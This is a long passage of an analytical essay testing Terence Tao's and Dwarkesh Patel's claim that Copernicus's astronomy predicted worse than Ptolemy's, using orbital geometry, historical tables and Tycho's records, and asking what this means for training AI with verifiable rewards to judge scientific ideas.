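# Copernicus, Ptolemy and the judging of AI-generated scientific ideas: Terence Tao's argument examined

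## What Tao said and the argument built on it

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy as an example of a theory that predicted the facts less well than the rival it later replaced. He was discussing how scientists might sort good ideas from bad once AI systems produce thousands of them. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, used the example to argue that developers cannot easily train AI to make great conceptual advances by rewarding it for passing quick, automatic checks. Much of AI's recent success in mathematics and programming relies on such checks, so if the argument holds, there is a limit to how far that success will extend to the rest of science. Whether it holds depends partly on sixteenth-century astronomy and partly on how developers train their models.

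The Dwarkesh Podcast released the conversation on 20 March 2026 as *Terence Tao – Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*. Patel had been asking about peer review in a world with billions of AI scientists. He observed that theories that turn out right often seem at first to have absurd consequences. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC, and critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moved. They do, but they are too far away for ancient observers to have seen it. Leibniz objected to Newton's gravity because it acted at a distance with no known mechanism, a difficulty that lasted until Einstein. Patel asked how a system of peer review for AI could notice that a theory is progress over the one before, even if reviewers can falsify it, and Tao answered with the example of Copernicus.

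### The astronomy behind the example

Mars normally drifts eastward against the background of stars. Roughly every twenty-six months it slows, stops, and moves westward for about ten weeks before turning eastward again. Astronomers call the westward stretch retrograde motion, and all the planets show it. Claudius Ptolemy, a Greek astronomer who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, explained it in his *Almagest* with the Earth at rest. In this Ptolemaic system a planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle travels round a larger one, the deferent. When the planet passes through the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, its motion on the epicycle is opposite to the centre's motion and faster, so an observer sees the planet go backward. Planets also vary in speed, so Ptolemy set the Earth a little off the centre of the deferent and chose another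 off-centre point, the equant, from which the motion along the deferent would look uniform. Astronomers still computed planetary positions this way in 1500.

Nicolaus Copernicus (1473–1543), a Polish church canon, moved the Sun to the middle in *De revolutionibus*, published the year he died. In his system retrograde motion is an effect of perspective. Mars seems to move backward when the Earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes it, much as a slower car does when seen from the one passing it. This removed the need for the large epicycles. But Copernicus believed that heavenly motions had to consist of uniform circular ones. He thought the equant broke this rule, so he replaced it with small epicycles of his own. His system therefore used more than one circle per planet, although people often picture it with only one.

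Tycho Brahe (1546–1601), a Danish nobleman, spent decades measuring the planets' positions with the naked eye, more precisely than anyone before him. He also proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Johannes Kepler (1571–1630), a German mathematician who worked with Tycho during Tycho's last years, used those measurements to show that the planets move in ellipses and speed up as they approach the Sun.

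### Tao's answer

Tao began by saying that "often, the ultimately correct theory initially is worse in many ways." He described Copernicus's theory as "a lot simpler but much less accurate" than Ptolemy's. Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory was more accurate, he said, because astronomers had spent a millennium improving it with many tweaks and increasingly complicated ad hoc fixes. The Sun-centred theory became the more accurate of the two only with Kepler's work. Tao explained that a partial solution looks worse than a wrong theory that somebody has completed to the point where it more or less answers all the questions.

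Tao says "much less accurate" with more confidence than the measured errors of the two systems justify (see the next section). Near the start of the interview, he had himself said that Copernicus's theory fit the observations that Greek, Arab and Indian astronomers had gathered over the centuries.

"Worse in many ways" also covers more than one kind of fault. Tao also cites Newton, who could not explain how gravity acts at a distance or why the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and Darwin, who did not know the mechanism of heredity. These are gaps in explanation. Newton's theory would have scored very well on predictions alone. Of the three, Tao describes only Copernicus as predicting worse than a rival, which matters a good deal if his case is meant to represent major advances in general.

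Tao made these remarks while discussing the volume of AI-generated ideas. He thinks AI has reduced the effort of generating ideas to almost zero, as the internet did for communication. People can now produce thousands of theories for a single problem, so the bottleneck has moved to verifying and evaluating them. Scientists can debate an individual paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they cannot do that for a thousand papers a day, and AI-generated submissions are already overwhelming journals' reviewers.

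Patel gave an example from Bell Labs in the 1940s, where one of many papers on the engineering of digital signals introduced the idea of the bit, which went on to matter in many other fields. Patel asked how anyone would spot the next such idea among millions of AI-written papers. Tao replied that a lot of it is "the test of time", and that deep learning stayed a niche for years before it produced results. He added that an idea's worth also depends on what other people later do with it. Ten is special as a base for numerals only because everyone has standardised on it. Similarly, another design might have taken the place of the transformer, the network architecture underneath modern language models, if it had been the first to handle language well. Tao concluded that because nobody can grade a scientific achievement without knowing its past and future context, this "may never be something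 that you can just reinforcement learn", as developers can with more localised problems.

Tao voiced that doubt about reinforcement learning before he brought up Copernicus's accuracy, and he based it on a different argument. If an idea's value depends partly on future events, nobody can fully score it today, even if it predicts well from the start. He would still have reason for that doubt if Copernicus turned out to have been as accurate as Ptolemy.

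Tao also said that generating ideas needs an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop", and his account of Kepler supports this. Kepler began with a theory he found beautiful, in which the five regular solids fit between the spheres of the six known planets. Tycho's data, by Tao's account ten times more precise than any before, showed that the theory was off by about 10 per cent, and after years of further work on the same data Kepler arrived at the ellipses. Another of Tao's examples, a rule that passed its early checks by a fluke, shows that a quick predictive check can accept a bad idea as well as reject a good one. Johann Bode's formula for the planets' distances from the Sun fit Uranus when William Herschel discovered it, then fit Ceres in the asteroid belt, but was far off for Neptune.

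### Patel's case against training on quick checks

The lesson about AI training is mainly Patel's. His short introduction to the episode responds to a view he attributes to other people, that AI will progress especially fast in science because science has tight verification loops. A verification loop is the time and the steps between proposing an idea and learning whether it is right. Patel says the loop for the shape of the solar system took decades or even millennia, and that for part of that time the better theory made worse predictions. He says the theory survived through some mixture of judgement and heuristics that nobody understands well enough to put into words, "much less codify into an RL loop".

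RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Patel's target is one form of it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A developer gives the model many problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. Because no person has to grade the attempts, the cycle can run an enormous number of times. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), described RLVR as the major new stage of training in 2025 and reported that models trained this way develop problem-solving strategies that look to humans like reasoning.

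To train a model on scientific theories by the same method, a developer would need a check that a program can run immediately. The obvious candidate is a short-term predictive check, which scores a new idea by how well it predicts data already in hand or quick to obtain. A model trained this way in 1543 would have been rewarded for predicting a table of observed planetary positions with small errors. If Ptolemy's methods gave smaller errors, each round of training would have made Sun-centred proposals a little rarer.

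Patel returned to the example in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, published on 7 April 2026. Disagreeing with Tao on one point, he now said that Copernicus's theory was not simpler either, and asked how anyone could have known in advance that it was right. Nielsen admitted that he did not entirely know. He finds it compelling, centuries later, that Newton explained the planets, the paths of thrown objects and the tides with a single set of ideas, but nobody could have taken that into account in 1543. Patel then wondered whether scientists' taste, such as a preference for parsimony, might work equally well across periods and disciplines, in which case developers could build it into AI systems even without a verification loop. Nielsen doubted this, arguing that researchers get stuck precisely where the heuristics that worked for them before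 do not apply.

Patel's essay of spring 2026, *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, grew out of this conversation. In it he disagrees with Tao about simplicity because Copernicus, having dropped the equant, had to add more epicycles to make up for it. On whether Copernicus had the better theory in 1543, Patel writes, "In some sense, it wasn't!" He grants it one advantage that people could have seen at the time, which is that retrograde motion followed naturally from it, while Ptolemy had to add it by hand. But Tycho's compromise shared that advantage. Patel uses other episodes, including the discovery of Neptune and the failed search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, to argue that scientists can hardly ever tell beforehand which line of research will succeed. He concludes that AI developers cannot easily build a reinforcement loop for big conceptual breakthroughs, because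 people recognise these only decades or centuries later. He also concludes that a society of AI scientists will need individual members with idiosyncratic biases, which they pursue for decades even against the evidence.

The disagreement about simplicity affects the argument. If Tao is right that the Copernican system was less accurate but much simpler, a developer could reward simplicity as well as accuracy, and that might well have kept the theory under consideration. On Patel's version, the theory was worse on both counts, so it would be much harder to design an automatic score that kept it. But this also makes Patel's argument harder to defend, because the fewer merits the theory had in 1543, the less clear it is that a judge who rejected it then was wrong.

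Patel now expects AI to advance much faster than he did in the spring. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), released on 13 November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expected it by 2030. His reason is that AI research, like mathematics, has plenty of verifiable proxies for progress, such as how well a model predicts text that its developers have held back from training. He also suggests testing how fast an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. This doesn't directly contradict the essay, which concerns ideas that lack such a proxy, but it does narrow the range of ideas to which the essay applies. Tao makes much the same distinction in *Math 2.0* (2026), a set of slides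 from October. He writes that mathematical proofs, unlike the products of most other disciplines, are objectively verifiable, and that AI performs far less well where tasks are subjective, depend on the real world or offer little data.

### The argument in five steps

Neither man sets the argument out formally. Put together, their remarks come to this:

1. In 1543 the Copernican system predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than the Ptolemaic system did.
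2. The Copernican system was nevertheless the better theory.
3. Such cases are common enough among major scientific advances to matter.
4. Anyone who selects ideas by short-term predictive checks would discard theories of this kind.
5. Therefore short-term predictive checks alone cannot judge AI-generated scientific ideas.

The following sections test these steps in order. The argument depends heavily on what "better" means in step 2. If it means closer to what astronomers later found, hardly anyone would dispute the claim, but a judge in 1543 could not have used that standard. It could also mean more promising on the evidence then available. A judge could have used that standard, but Patel himself partly denies that the claim is true in this sense.

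The word "alone" in step 5 leaves room for a developer to combine predictive checks with something else. Patel's stronger thesis, that there is no easy way to train for conceptual breakthroughs, needs the further premise that nobody can turn whatever scientists relied on instead of prediction into a reward. His only support for this premise is that nobody has yet specified what scientists relied on.

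On step 3, Tao said "often", but later in the same interview he acknowledged how little evidence there is. We have one timeline of history, with maybe a hundred stories of turning points, and he would want something like a million alien civilisations, each with its own history of science, before he could say with any confidence what a good strategy for progress looks like.

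## Was Copernicus's model less accurate than Ptolemy's?

Sixteenth-century astronomers seldom worked out a planet's position directly from the *Almagest* or *De revolutionibus*. They used tables precomputed from one theory or the other, or an ephemeris, an almanac that listed the planets' positions day by day. The Alfonsine tables, which astronomers in Toledo compiled for King Alfonso X of Castile in the thirteenth century, followed Ptolemy. The Prutenic tables, which the German astronomer Erasmus Reinhold published in 1551, followed Copernicus. A failed prediction could result from an error in the theory's geometry, in the numbers used with it (such as the planet's position on a starting date), or in the arithmetic.

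Tao's phrase "much less accurate" is too strong, whether it means the geometry or the tables. We can check the geometry with a little trigonometry, but for the tables we have to rely on astronomers' observations from the time and historians' later recomputations.

### Why moving the Sun changes no prediction

Suppose the Earth is one unit east of the Sun and Mars is one and a half units north of the Sun. Someone on the Earth then sees Mars along an arrow that runs one unit west and one and a half units north. If the Earth is instead treated as fixed and the Sun as moving, the Sun is still one unit west of the Earth at that moment and Mars is still one and a half units north of the Sun, so the arrow is the same. At every moment, the arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of the arrow from the Earth to the Sun and the arrow from the Sun to Mars, whichever body the astronomer treats as fixed.

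Ptolemy was adding the same two arrows without knowing it. Richard Fitzpatrick, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who has rebuilt Ptolemy's system in modern mathematics, points out in *A Modern Almagest* (2013) that for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn the deferent stands for the planet's orbit round the Sun, and the epicycle for the Earth's orbit. For Mercury and Venus it is the other way round. So exchanging the Earth and the Sun, as Copernicus did, could not by itself make any predicted position more or less accurate.

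Both systems put Mars in essentially the same place in the sky, so Tycho tried in the 1580s to decide between them by measuring how far away it was, as the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich recounts in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (2011). The attempt failed because the planets are about twenty times more distant than anyone then believed.

The two theories could still differ in their predictions if they made the planets speed up and slow down differently. Copernicus did change this part of the theory, because he refused to use the equant.

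### The two models of Mars

Mars is a good test of the two models because, of the planets Ptolemy and Copernicus knew, only Mercury has a more eccentric orbit. The eccentricity of Mars's orbit, e, is about 0.093, so the Sun is off the centre of the orbit by about 9.3 per cent of the orbit's radius. Mars moves fastest at perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, and slowest at aphelion, the farthest point. Let M be an angle that is zero at perihelion and grows at a steady rate, reaching 360 degrees when Mars returns to perihelion 687 days later. If Mars moved round the Sun at a steady rate, M would give its direction from the Sun. Mars actually runs ahead of M on the way out to aphelion and lags behind it on the way back, and a model has to reproduce this lead and lag.

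In a heliocentric version of Ptolemy's model, Mars moves on a circle of radius 1 whose centre lies a distance e from the Sun, towards aphelion. The equant lies in the same direction, at a distance 2e from the Sun. Seen from the equant, Mars is always in the direction M.

To find its direction from the Sun, draw the line from the equant to Mars and drop a perpendicular onto it from the Sun. The perpendicular has length 2e sin M and meets the line at a distance 2e cos M from the equant. By Pythagoras, Mars itself is at a distance e cos M + √(1 − e² sin² M) from the equant. Subtracting one distance from the other gives the stretch of line between the foot of the perpendicular and Mars. The direction of Mars from the Sun therefore exceeds M by an angle q, where

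tan q = 2e sin M / (√(1 − e² sin² M) − e cos M).

Copernicus put the centre of his circle farther from the Sun, at a distance of (3/2)e. A point moves round this circle at a steady rate as seen from the centre, carrying a small epicycle of radius (1/2)e. Mars moves round the epicycle so that the line from the epicycle's centre to Mars always makes an angle M with the line running outward from the centre of the large circle. The epicycle shifts Mars slightly outward at perihelion and slightly inward at aphelion, so the planet's distance from the Sun at each of these points is the same as in Ptolemy's model.

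The same construction with a perpendicular works here. The large circle contributes (3/2)e sin M to the sideways distance and the epicycle adds (1/2)e sin M, making 2e sin M again. Along the line, the distance is 1 − (3/2)e cos M + (1/2)e cos M, or 1 − e cos M. Hence

tan q = 2e sin M / (1 − e cos M).

The two formulas are the same except that Ptolemy's has a square root where Copernicus's has 1. For Mars, that square root never falls below 0.9957. Copernicus reproduced the effect of the equant almost exactly using only steady circular motions.

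When e is small, a series is a convenient way to write each model's result, with each term much smaller than the one before. Fitzpatrick does this for both older models in *Model of Ptolemy* (2010) and *Model of Copernicus* (2010), and for the ellipse in *Model of Kepler* (2010). To second order in e, with angles in radians, the results are as follows.

| Model | Direction of Mars from the Sun | Distance from the Sun |
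|---|---|---|
| Kepler's ellipse | M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M | 1 − e cos M + e² sin² M |
| Ptolemy's equant | M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M | 1 − e cos M + (3/2)e² sin² M |
| Copernicus's off-centre circle and small epicycle | M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M | 1 − e cos M + 2e² sin² M |
| One circle centred on the Sun, steady speed | M | 1 |

Kepler's ellipse is very nearly the true orbit. Both older models miss the planet's direction by (1/4)e² sin 2M, which for Mars is at most about 7.5 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty across. With the exact formulas, which include the smaller terms that the table leaves out, the worst error on the perihelion side of the orbit is about 9 arcminutes for Ptolemy's model and 10 for Copernicus's. On the aphelion side it is about 6 and 5, respectively. The two models differ from each other by roughly e³ sin³ M, which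 is less than 3 arcminutes. Tycho's typical error of observation was 2 arcminutes or less, much smaller than that of any earlier observer.

Ptolemy's model has a small advantage in distance. Its distance from the Sun to Mars is wrong by at most 0.4 per cent of the orbit's radius, and Copernicus's by at most 0.9 per cent. An error in distance changes where Mars appears from the Earth unless the Earth is directly between Mars and the Sun. When the Earth is in the least favourable place, the two models differ by about a quarter of a degree. Fitzpatrick writes in *A Modern Almagest* that Ptolemy's model is "also more accurate" than Copernicus's, but for Mars his formulas support only this small advantage.

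The last row of the table shows the popular picture of Copernicus's system, with one circle per planet. It lacks the term 2e sin M, so it would put Mars in the wrong direction by more than 10 degrees as seen from the Sun, and by even more as seen from the Earth when Mars is close. That theory would have been a lot simpler and much less accurate than Ptolemy's, as Tao said, but Copernicus did not publish it.

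### Errors of five degrees in both sets of tables

On this reckoning, either theory should have predicted Mars's position to within a fraction of a degree, but the tables did far worse. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), Gingerich compared the leading ephemerides with modern calculations of where the planets were in the sixteenth century. He used the Ptolemaic ephemerides of Johannes Stoeffler and Cyprian Leowitz, and the Copernican ones of Johannes Stadius, Michael Maestlin and Giovanni Magini. The errors for Mars sometimes reached about 5 degrees in the Ptolemaic ephemerides and nearly 5 degrees in the Copernican ones. Each group had its own pattern of errors, which recurred after fifteen and after thirty-two years.

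The most famous case is from August 1593, when Mars was close to the Earth. Gingerich (2020), in *Gallucci's pseudo Copernican equatorium, Venice, 1593*, works through the planet's position for 10 August by both methods. Tycho observed Mars at 16 degrees 7½ minutes of Pisces. The Prutenic tables put it at 12 degrees, more than 4 degrees too far west, and the Alfonsine tables put it at 21 degrees 26 minutes, more than 5 degrees too far east.

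Gingerich's calculations also count against Tao's idea that a millennium of ad hoc fixes had put Ptolemy's theory ahead. He recomputed the Alfonsine tables and found that for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn they used the theory as Ptolemy had left it, with one epicycle and an equant for each planet. Nearly all the numbers were also Ptolemy's, and the only real addition concerned the slow drift of the whole sky against the seasons. The daily positions Gingerich then generated from the tables for three centuries agreed so closely with Stoeffler's that Stoeffler must have used the same simple theory. Almost no recorded observations survive from before 1450 either, so medieval astronomers would have had little data for refining it.

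Gingerich was arguing against the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had written that Ptolemaic astronomy was in a state of crisis before Copernicus. Robert Griffiths defended Kuhn in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988) without disputing the figures. He argued that equal errors show only that Copernicus failed to fix the problem, and that Copernicus may have seen that his system had more potential to reduce the errors. He also noted that historians had come to credit the Maragha school, a group of medieval Islamic astronomers, with real advances on Ptolemy, some of which Copernicus may have known. So Tao is right that people worked on the theory in the intervening centuries, but their work did not make the tables Europeans used in 1500 any more accurate.

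Griffiths cites the historian Derek de Solla Price, who judged Ptolemy much more favourably. Price held in 1959 that the theory of the *Almagest* worked perfectly in its own time, within the limits of naked-eye observation. This may be roughly fair to the geometry, but it cannot be true of the Alfonsine tables, since anyone who knows the stars can see a 5-degree error without an instrument.

### Why the errors were so large

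Astronomers could have made models based on circles much more accurate than they did. Kepler tried an equant model for Mars before he tried the ellipse. He dropped Ptolemy's rule that the centre of the circle lies halfway between the Sun and the equant, and instead fitted its position to the observations. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), on the mathematics blog Diagonal Argument, shows why this helped. If the centre lies five eighths of the way from the Sun to the equant, the e² term becomes (5/4)e² sin 2M, exactly as in the ellipse.

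Kepler found nearly this division by trial and error, after at least seventy rounds of calculation. His model gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within 2 arcminutes, but its distances were wrong. To fit the latitudes of Mars (its angular distance above or below the Sun's yearly path through the stars), the centre of the orbit had to be between 0.080 and 0.099 of the orbit's radius from the Sun. Kepler's model put it at 0.113, whereas Ptolemy's halfway rule would have given 0.093. A circular orbit could get either the directions or the distances right, but not both.

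Gearhart (1985), in *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, calculated that fairly simple extensions of the circular models could have overcome even this limit and matched Tycho's observations in both longitude (position along the Sun's path) and latitude. One extension was to measure the planets' motions from the Sun itself. Copernicus had measured them from the centre of the Earth's orbit, which is a slightly different point. Others needed one or two extra epicycles, which Gearhart thinks astronomers of the time could easily have added. Fitzpatrick (2010) suggests that if Tycho's data had been slightly poorer, or the orbit of Mars slightly rounder, Kepler might have stopped at a perfected version of Ptolemy's model.

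Copernicus's model had a more serious fault in its treatment of the Earth. Ptolemy, for simplicity, had let each planet move round its epicycle at a steady speed. For Mars, the epicycle stands for the Earth's orbit, so when Copernicus converted the system, the Earth kept that steady speed. It became the only planet that did not speed up near the Sun. To account for the unequal seasons, Copernicus placed the Earth's circle off-centre by twice the correct amount. Fitzpatrick shows that this kind of arrangement gives the direction of the Sun fairly well but doubles the variation in its distance. The Earth was therefore in slightly the wrong place, which affected the predicted direction of every other planet.

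Ptolemy's system has the same weakness. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, finds that the system's best possible precision is of the order of e², but that fully achieving this would require shifting the epicycles off-centre as well as the deferents.

The error also grew as Mars came closer to the Earth. When Mars is at perihelion and the Earth lies between it and the Sun, Mars is nearly four times as far from the Sun as from the Earth, so a small sideways displacement looks nearly four times as large from the Earth as from the Sun. According to Gingerich, this is how the 8-arcminute error that led Kepler to give up the circle could grow to nearly half a degree as seen from the Earth. Kepler had already corrected the Earth's orbit by halving its offset and letting the Earth's speed vary, which Gingerich says reduced the worst error for Mars from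 nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree. Ellipses then reduced it to about 2 arcminutes.

Gingerich attributes all of the 5-degree error to the Earth's orbit. This seems too much, because both sets of tables shared that fault, which would not by itself make one prediction 4 degrees too far west and the other 5 degrees too far east. Halving the offset moves the Earth by less than 2 per cent of its distance from the Sun, which alone could change the direction of Mars by less than 3 degrees, even when Mars is closest to the Earth. At least part of the error must have come from the numbers in the tables.

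Many of those numbers were very old. Gingerich explains that Copernicus used Ptolemy's observations to determine the quantities that change with time, and checked them against newer observations where he could. His system needed as many parameters as Ptolemy's, with very similar values. Ptolemy had also put the slow drift of the sky at one degree a century, when it is closer to one degree in 71 years. Later astronomers had added a correction, but it was failing by Copernicus's day. A small error in a planet's assumed rate of motion adds up over fourteen centuries, whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre.

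### Tycho's comparisons

Gingerich's figure of 5 degrees describes the worst errors, and two sets of tables can have equally large worst errors even if one is usually more accurate. We can use Tycho's notebooks to find out which was closer on an ordinary night. An essay in the review *Inference* extracts every case in which Tycho compared an observed position with the predictions of both theories. The first is from 1 May 1564, when he was seventeen, and the last is from 1601, the year he died. The essay describes the notebooks as the only extensive record of such comparisons to survive from the sixteenth century.

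The table shows how often each theory was the closer.

| | Longitude: Ptolemy | Longitude: Copernicus | Ties | Latitude: Ptolemy | Latitude: Copernicus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 11 | 20 | 1 | 11 | 19 | 1 |
| Venus | 19 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Mars | 7 | 51 | 1 | 38 | 17 | 2 |
| Jupiter | 7 | 35 | 1 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Saturn | 16 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 17 | 0 |
| Sun | 54 | 15 | 4 | – | – | – |
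| Moon | 8 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 122 | 172 | 7 | 118 | 76 | 4 |

For longitude, Copernicus was closer in 172 of 301 comparisons and Ptolemy in 122. Without the Sun and the Moon, Copernicus's lead grows to 147 against 60 for the five planets. Ptolemy did much better on the Sun, which fits with Copernicus's poor treatment of the Earth's orbit, since the Sun's apparent motion is the Earth's motion seen from the Earth. Ptolemy was also closer more often for latitude, by 118 to 76. Copernicus had kept much of Ptolemy's complicated scheme for latitudes, and he let the tilts of the orbits vary although they are very nearly constant.

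The sizes of the errors favour Copernicus more strongly than the counts do. When his tables were more accurate for Saturn, the margin was typically 2 degrees, but when Ptolemy's were more accurate, it was typically 3 arcminutes. In early June 1591, the Alfonsine tables were off by more than 4 degrees for Mars, while the Prutenic tables were within about a quarter of a degree.

The comparisons are far from a random sample, so these numbers should be interpreted with care. An error in a table changes slowly, so ten nights in a row provide little more evidence than one. Fifteen of Ptolemy's sixteen wins for Saturn come from fifteen nights between February and April 1600, when both tables were wrong by about 40 arcminutes and differed from each other by at most 5. Ptolemy won all nine comparisons for Venus in April 1589, and Copernicus won all eight in the autumn of 1591. More than half of the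 comparisons for Mars date from 1591 and 1593.

The data also contain slips. The recorded Ptolemaic error for Mars is less than 3 arcminutes on 24 August 1593, but about 5 degrees on the surrounding nights. *Inference* notes that this is probably a mistake in recording the prediction, but still counts the night as a win for Ptolemy. On 30 July 1593 the two theories have identical errors, which looks like a copying mistake, and the essay scores the night as a tie. Correcting both would help Copernicus a little.

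The main problem with Tycho's comparison is that the tables differed greatly in age. The Alfonsine tables were three centuries old when he began, and most of their numbers were much older, whereas Reinhold's Prutenic tables came out in 1551 and drew on Copernicus's newer observations. Some of the Prutenic tables' advantage must be due to this difference.

Tycho's notes on the lunar eclipse of 7 November 1584 show how much accuracy depended on the particular table. The two predictions based on Copernicus's theory were farther apart than the two in the Ptolemaic tradition. The Prutenic tables, which were Copernican, gave the eclipse's timing to within 2 minutes, but Maestlin's Copernican prediction was off by more than an hour and a half. The Ptolemaic predictions were off by about an hour and twenty minutes in the Alfonsine tables and by less than an hour in Georg von Peuerbach's.

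An astronomer could also adopt Copernicus's numbers without his cosmology. Giovanni Paolo Gallucci did so in Venice in 1593, in a book of rotating paper discs for calculating planetary positions. He explained the planets' motions with the Earth at the centre, but Gingerich found that he took the numbers from the Prutenic tables.

*Inference* concludes from Tycho's comparisons that astronomers had a good and purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory. The comparisons gave them a good reason to use the Prutenic tables, but not to adopt the theory behind them. The essay adds that the comparisons must have influenced Tycho, who made the planets circle the Sun in his own system. But as the philosopher Vincenzo Crupi (2023) points out in *The case of early Copernicanism*, the planets follow the same paths round the Earth in that system as in Ptolemy's. Tycho could therefore have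 made the same predictions without centring any planet's orbit on the Sun.

### How the story of the less accurate theory spread

Kuhn distinguished the tables from the theory in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957). In the passage that *Inference* quotes, he called Reinhold's tables measurably superior to the old ones for most purposes, but added that Copernicus's system was "intrinsically no more accurate than Ptolemy's". The evidence supports both claims.

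In his far more widely read book of 1962, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn dropped the point about the tables and wrote that before Kepler's work the theory had "scarcely improved upon" Ptolemy's predictions. This was a change of emphasis, since his verdict on the theory is the same in both books, but *Inference* treats it as a reversal and blames it for half a century of error among historians. Gingerich wrote in 1973 that before Tycho there was relatively little way to tell which tables were more accurate. In his 1975 article, he observed that Tycho's comparisons usually favored Copernicus.

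None of them said that Copernicus predicted worse. But in 1990 the economist N. Gregory Mankiw did, in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. He used the two systems as a parable for macroeconomics, much as Tao would use them for AI thirty-six years later. Mankiw wrote that Copernicus's system was more elegant and in the end more useful, but that for many years it did not work as well: "For predicting the positions of the planets, the Ptolemaic system was superior." *Inference* calls the claim surprising, given that the standard sources of the time were Kuhn and Gingerich. Still, the claim is appealing because the parable is better if the winning theory starts out worse than its rival rather than about the same.

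### What remains of the first step

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the argument's first step, namely that in 1543 the Copernican system was not clearly better than the Ptolemaic system at predicting the planets' positions. This is close to the prevailing view among specialists. Crupi traces the opinion that the evidence available up to about 1600 was not enough to choose between the two systems through more than a century of scholarship, but disagrees with much of what philosophers have concluded from it.

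The change matters for the fourth step, about what short-term predictive checks would discard. In 1543 a judge would have had few observations beyond those of Ptolemy and Copernicus, and each man had fitted his model to his own. On that evidence, the Copernican system would have scored about the same as Ptolemy's. A judge would have kept it if theories only had to predict about as well as the best one, but rejected it if a new theory had to beat the old one.

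## What made the Copernican system better before it predicted better

The two systems predicted the planets' positions about equally well, so the argument's second step, that Copernicus had the better theory, has to rest on some other merit. Its defenders usually say that his theory was closer to the truth, simpler, more unified or more fruitful. Any of these merits can be impossible to detect when a theory first appears, so for each one we need to ask what an astronomer reading *De revolutionibus* in 1543 could have seen.

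Nobody in 1543 could judge either theory by its closeness to the truth, and many astronomers did not think it was their job to try. Copernicus's book opened with an unsigned note by its proofreader, the Lutheran clergyman Andreas Osiander, who told readers that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable. As Gingerich explains in *Truth in Science* (2003), this view fit the usual division of labour at the universities, where astronomers taught the geometry of the heavens and philosophers taught their physical nature.

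Philosophers call it epistemic luck when someone believes a truth without adequate grounds. Crupi, in the version of his essay in *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), uses the term for the view he opposes, that sixteenth-century Copernicans were right only by luck. To refute that view, he has to find a merit of the Copernican system that people could see at the time and that gave them a reason to believe it.

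### Counting circles

Tao told Patel that Copernicus's theory was "a lot simpler" than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had loaded with ad hoc fixes. Copernicus counted thirty-four circles in his own system at the end of the *Commentariolus*, an early sketch of his theory. The popular claim that Ptolemy's followers needed eighty is a myth, according to Gingerich, who recomputed the Alfonsine tables and found no piled-up epicycles. He notes that another scholar traced the comparison of eighty with thirty-four to an 1898 history of astronomy. Gingerich also found an edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that gave each planet forty to sixty epicycles by the thirteenth century.

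To compare like with like, Gingerich counted only the circles that determine the longitudes of the Sun, the Moon and the planets. Copernicus used 18 and Ptolemy 15. The numbers depend on what counts as a circle (including the slow turning of some of the orbits would bring Copernicus to 22), but his system isn't much simpler on any reasonable count. A reader in 1543 could have counted the circles and found the new theory slightly more complicated. Patel was therefore right to disagree with Tao about simplicity, but wrong to write in his essay that Ptolemy's model had been gathering corrective epicycles for millennia.

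The result is different if we leave out the devices that make each planet speed up and slow down. Ptolemy then needs eleven circles, two for each of the five planets and one for the Sun, while Copernicus needs six, one for each planet including the Earth. Copernicus's contemporaries praised him for this kind of simplicity. Georg Joachim Rheticus, his only pupil, compared God to a clockmaker who leaves out every superfluous wheel. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), objects that Rheticus's only argument for nature's being frugal was that Galen had said so. The six-circle version also misplaces Mars by more than 10 degrees, so Copernicus could not claim its simplicity for the theory he used to make predictions.

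### One orbit in place of five coincidences

Ptolemy's model of each planet is tied to the Sun in a way that a count of circles does not show. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that moves at a steady rate. For Mercury and Venus, the centre of the epicycle always lies in the direction of the mean Sun. Epicycles don't have to work this way. As Myrvold points out, Ptolemy could have given a planet any number of backward loops per cycle by changing its speed on the epicycle. He knew about the connection and built it into each planet's model separately. In the fifteenth century the geocentric astronomer Peuerbach called the Sun "the common mirror and measure" of the planets' motions, but neither he nor Ptolemy had an explanation for the connection.

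If the Earth moves, the epicycle of an outer planet represents the Earth's own orbit, so the epicycle's radius has to stay parallel to the line between the Earth and the Sun. Mars goes backward only around opposition, when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, because that is when the Earth overtakes it. The mathematician Gemma Frisius wrote soon after 1543 that this had been merely a "fact in itself" since antiquity and that Copernicus had given the reason for it.

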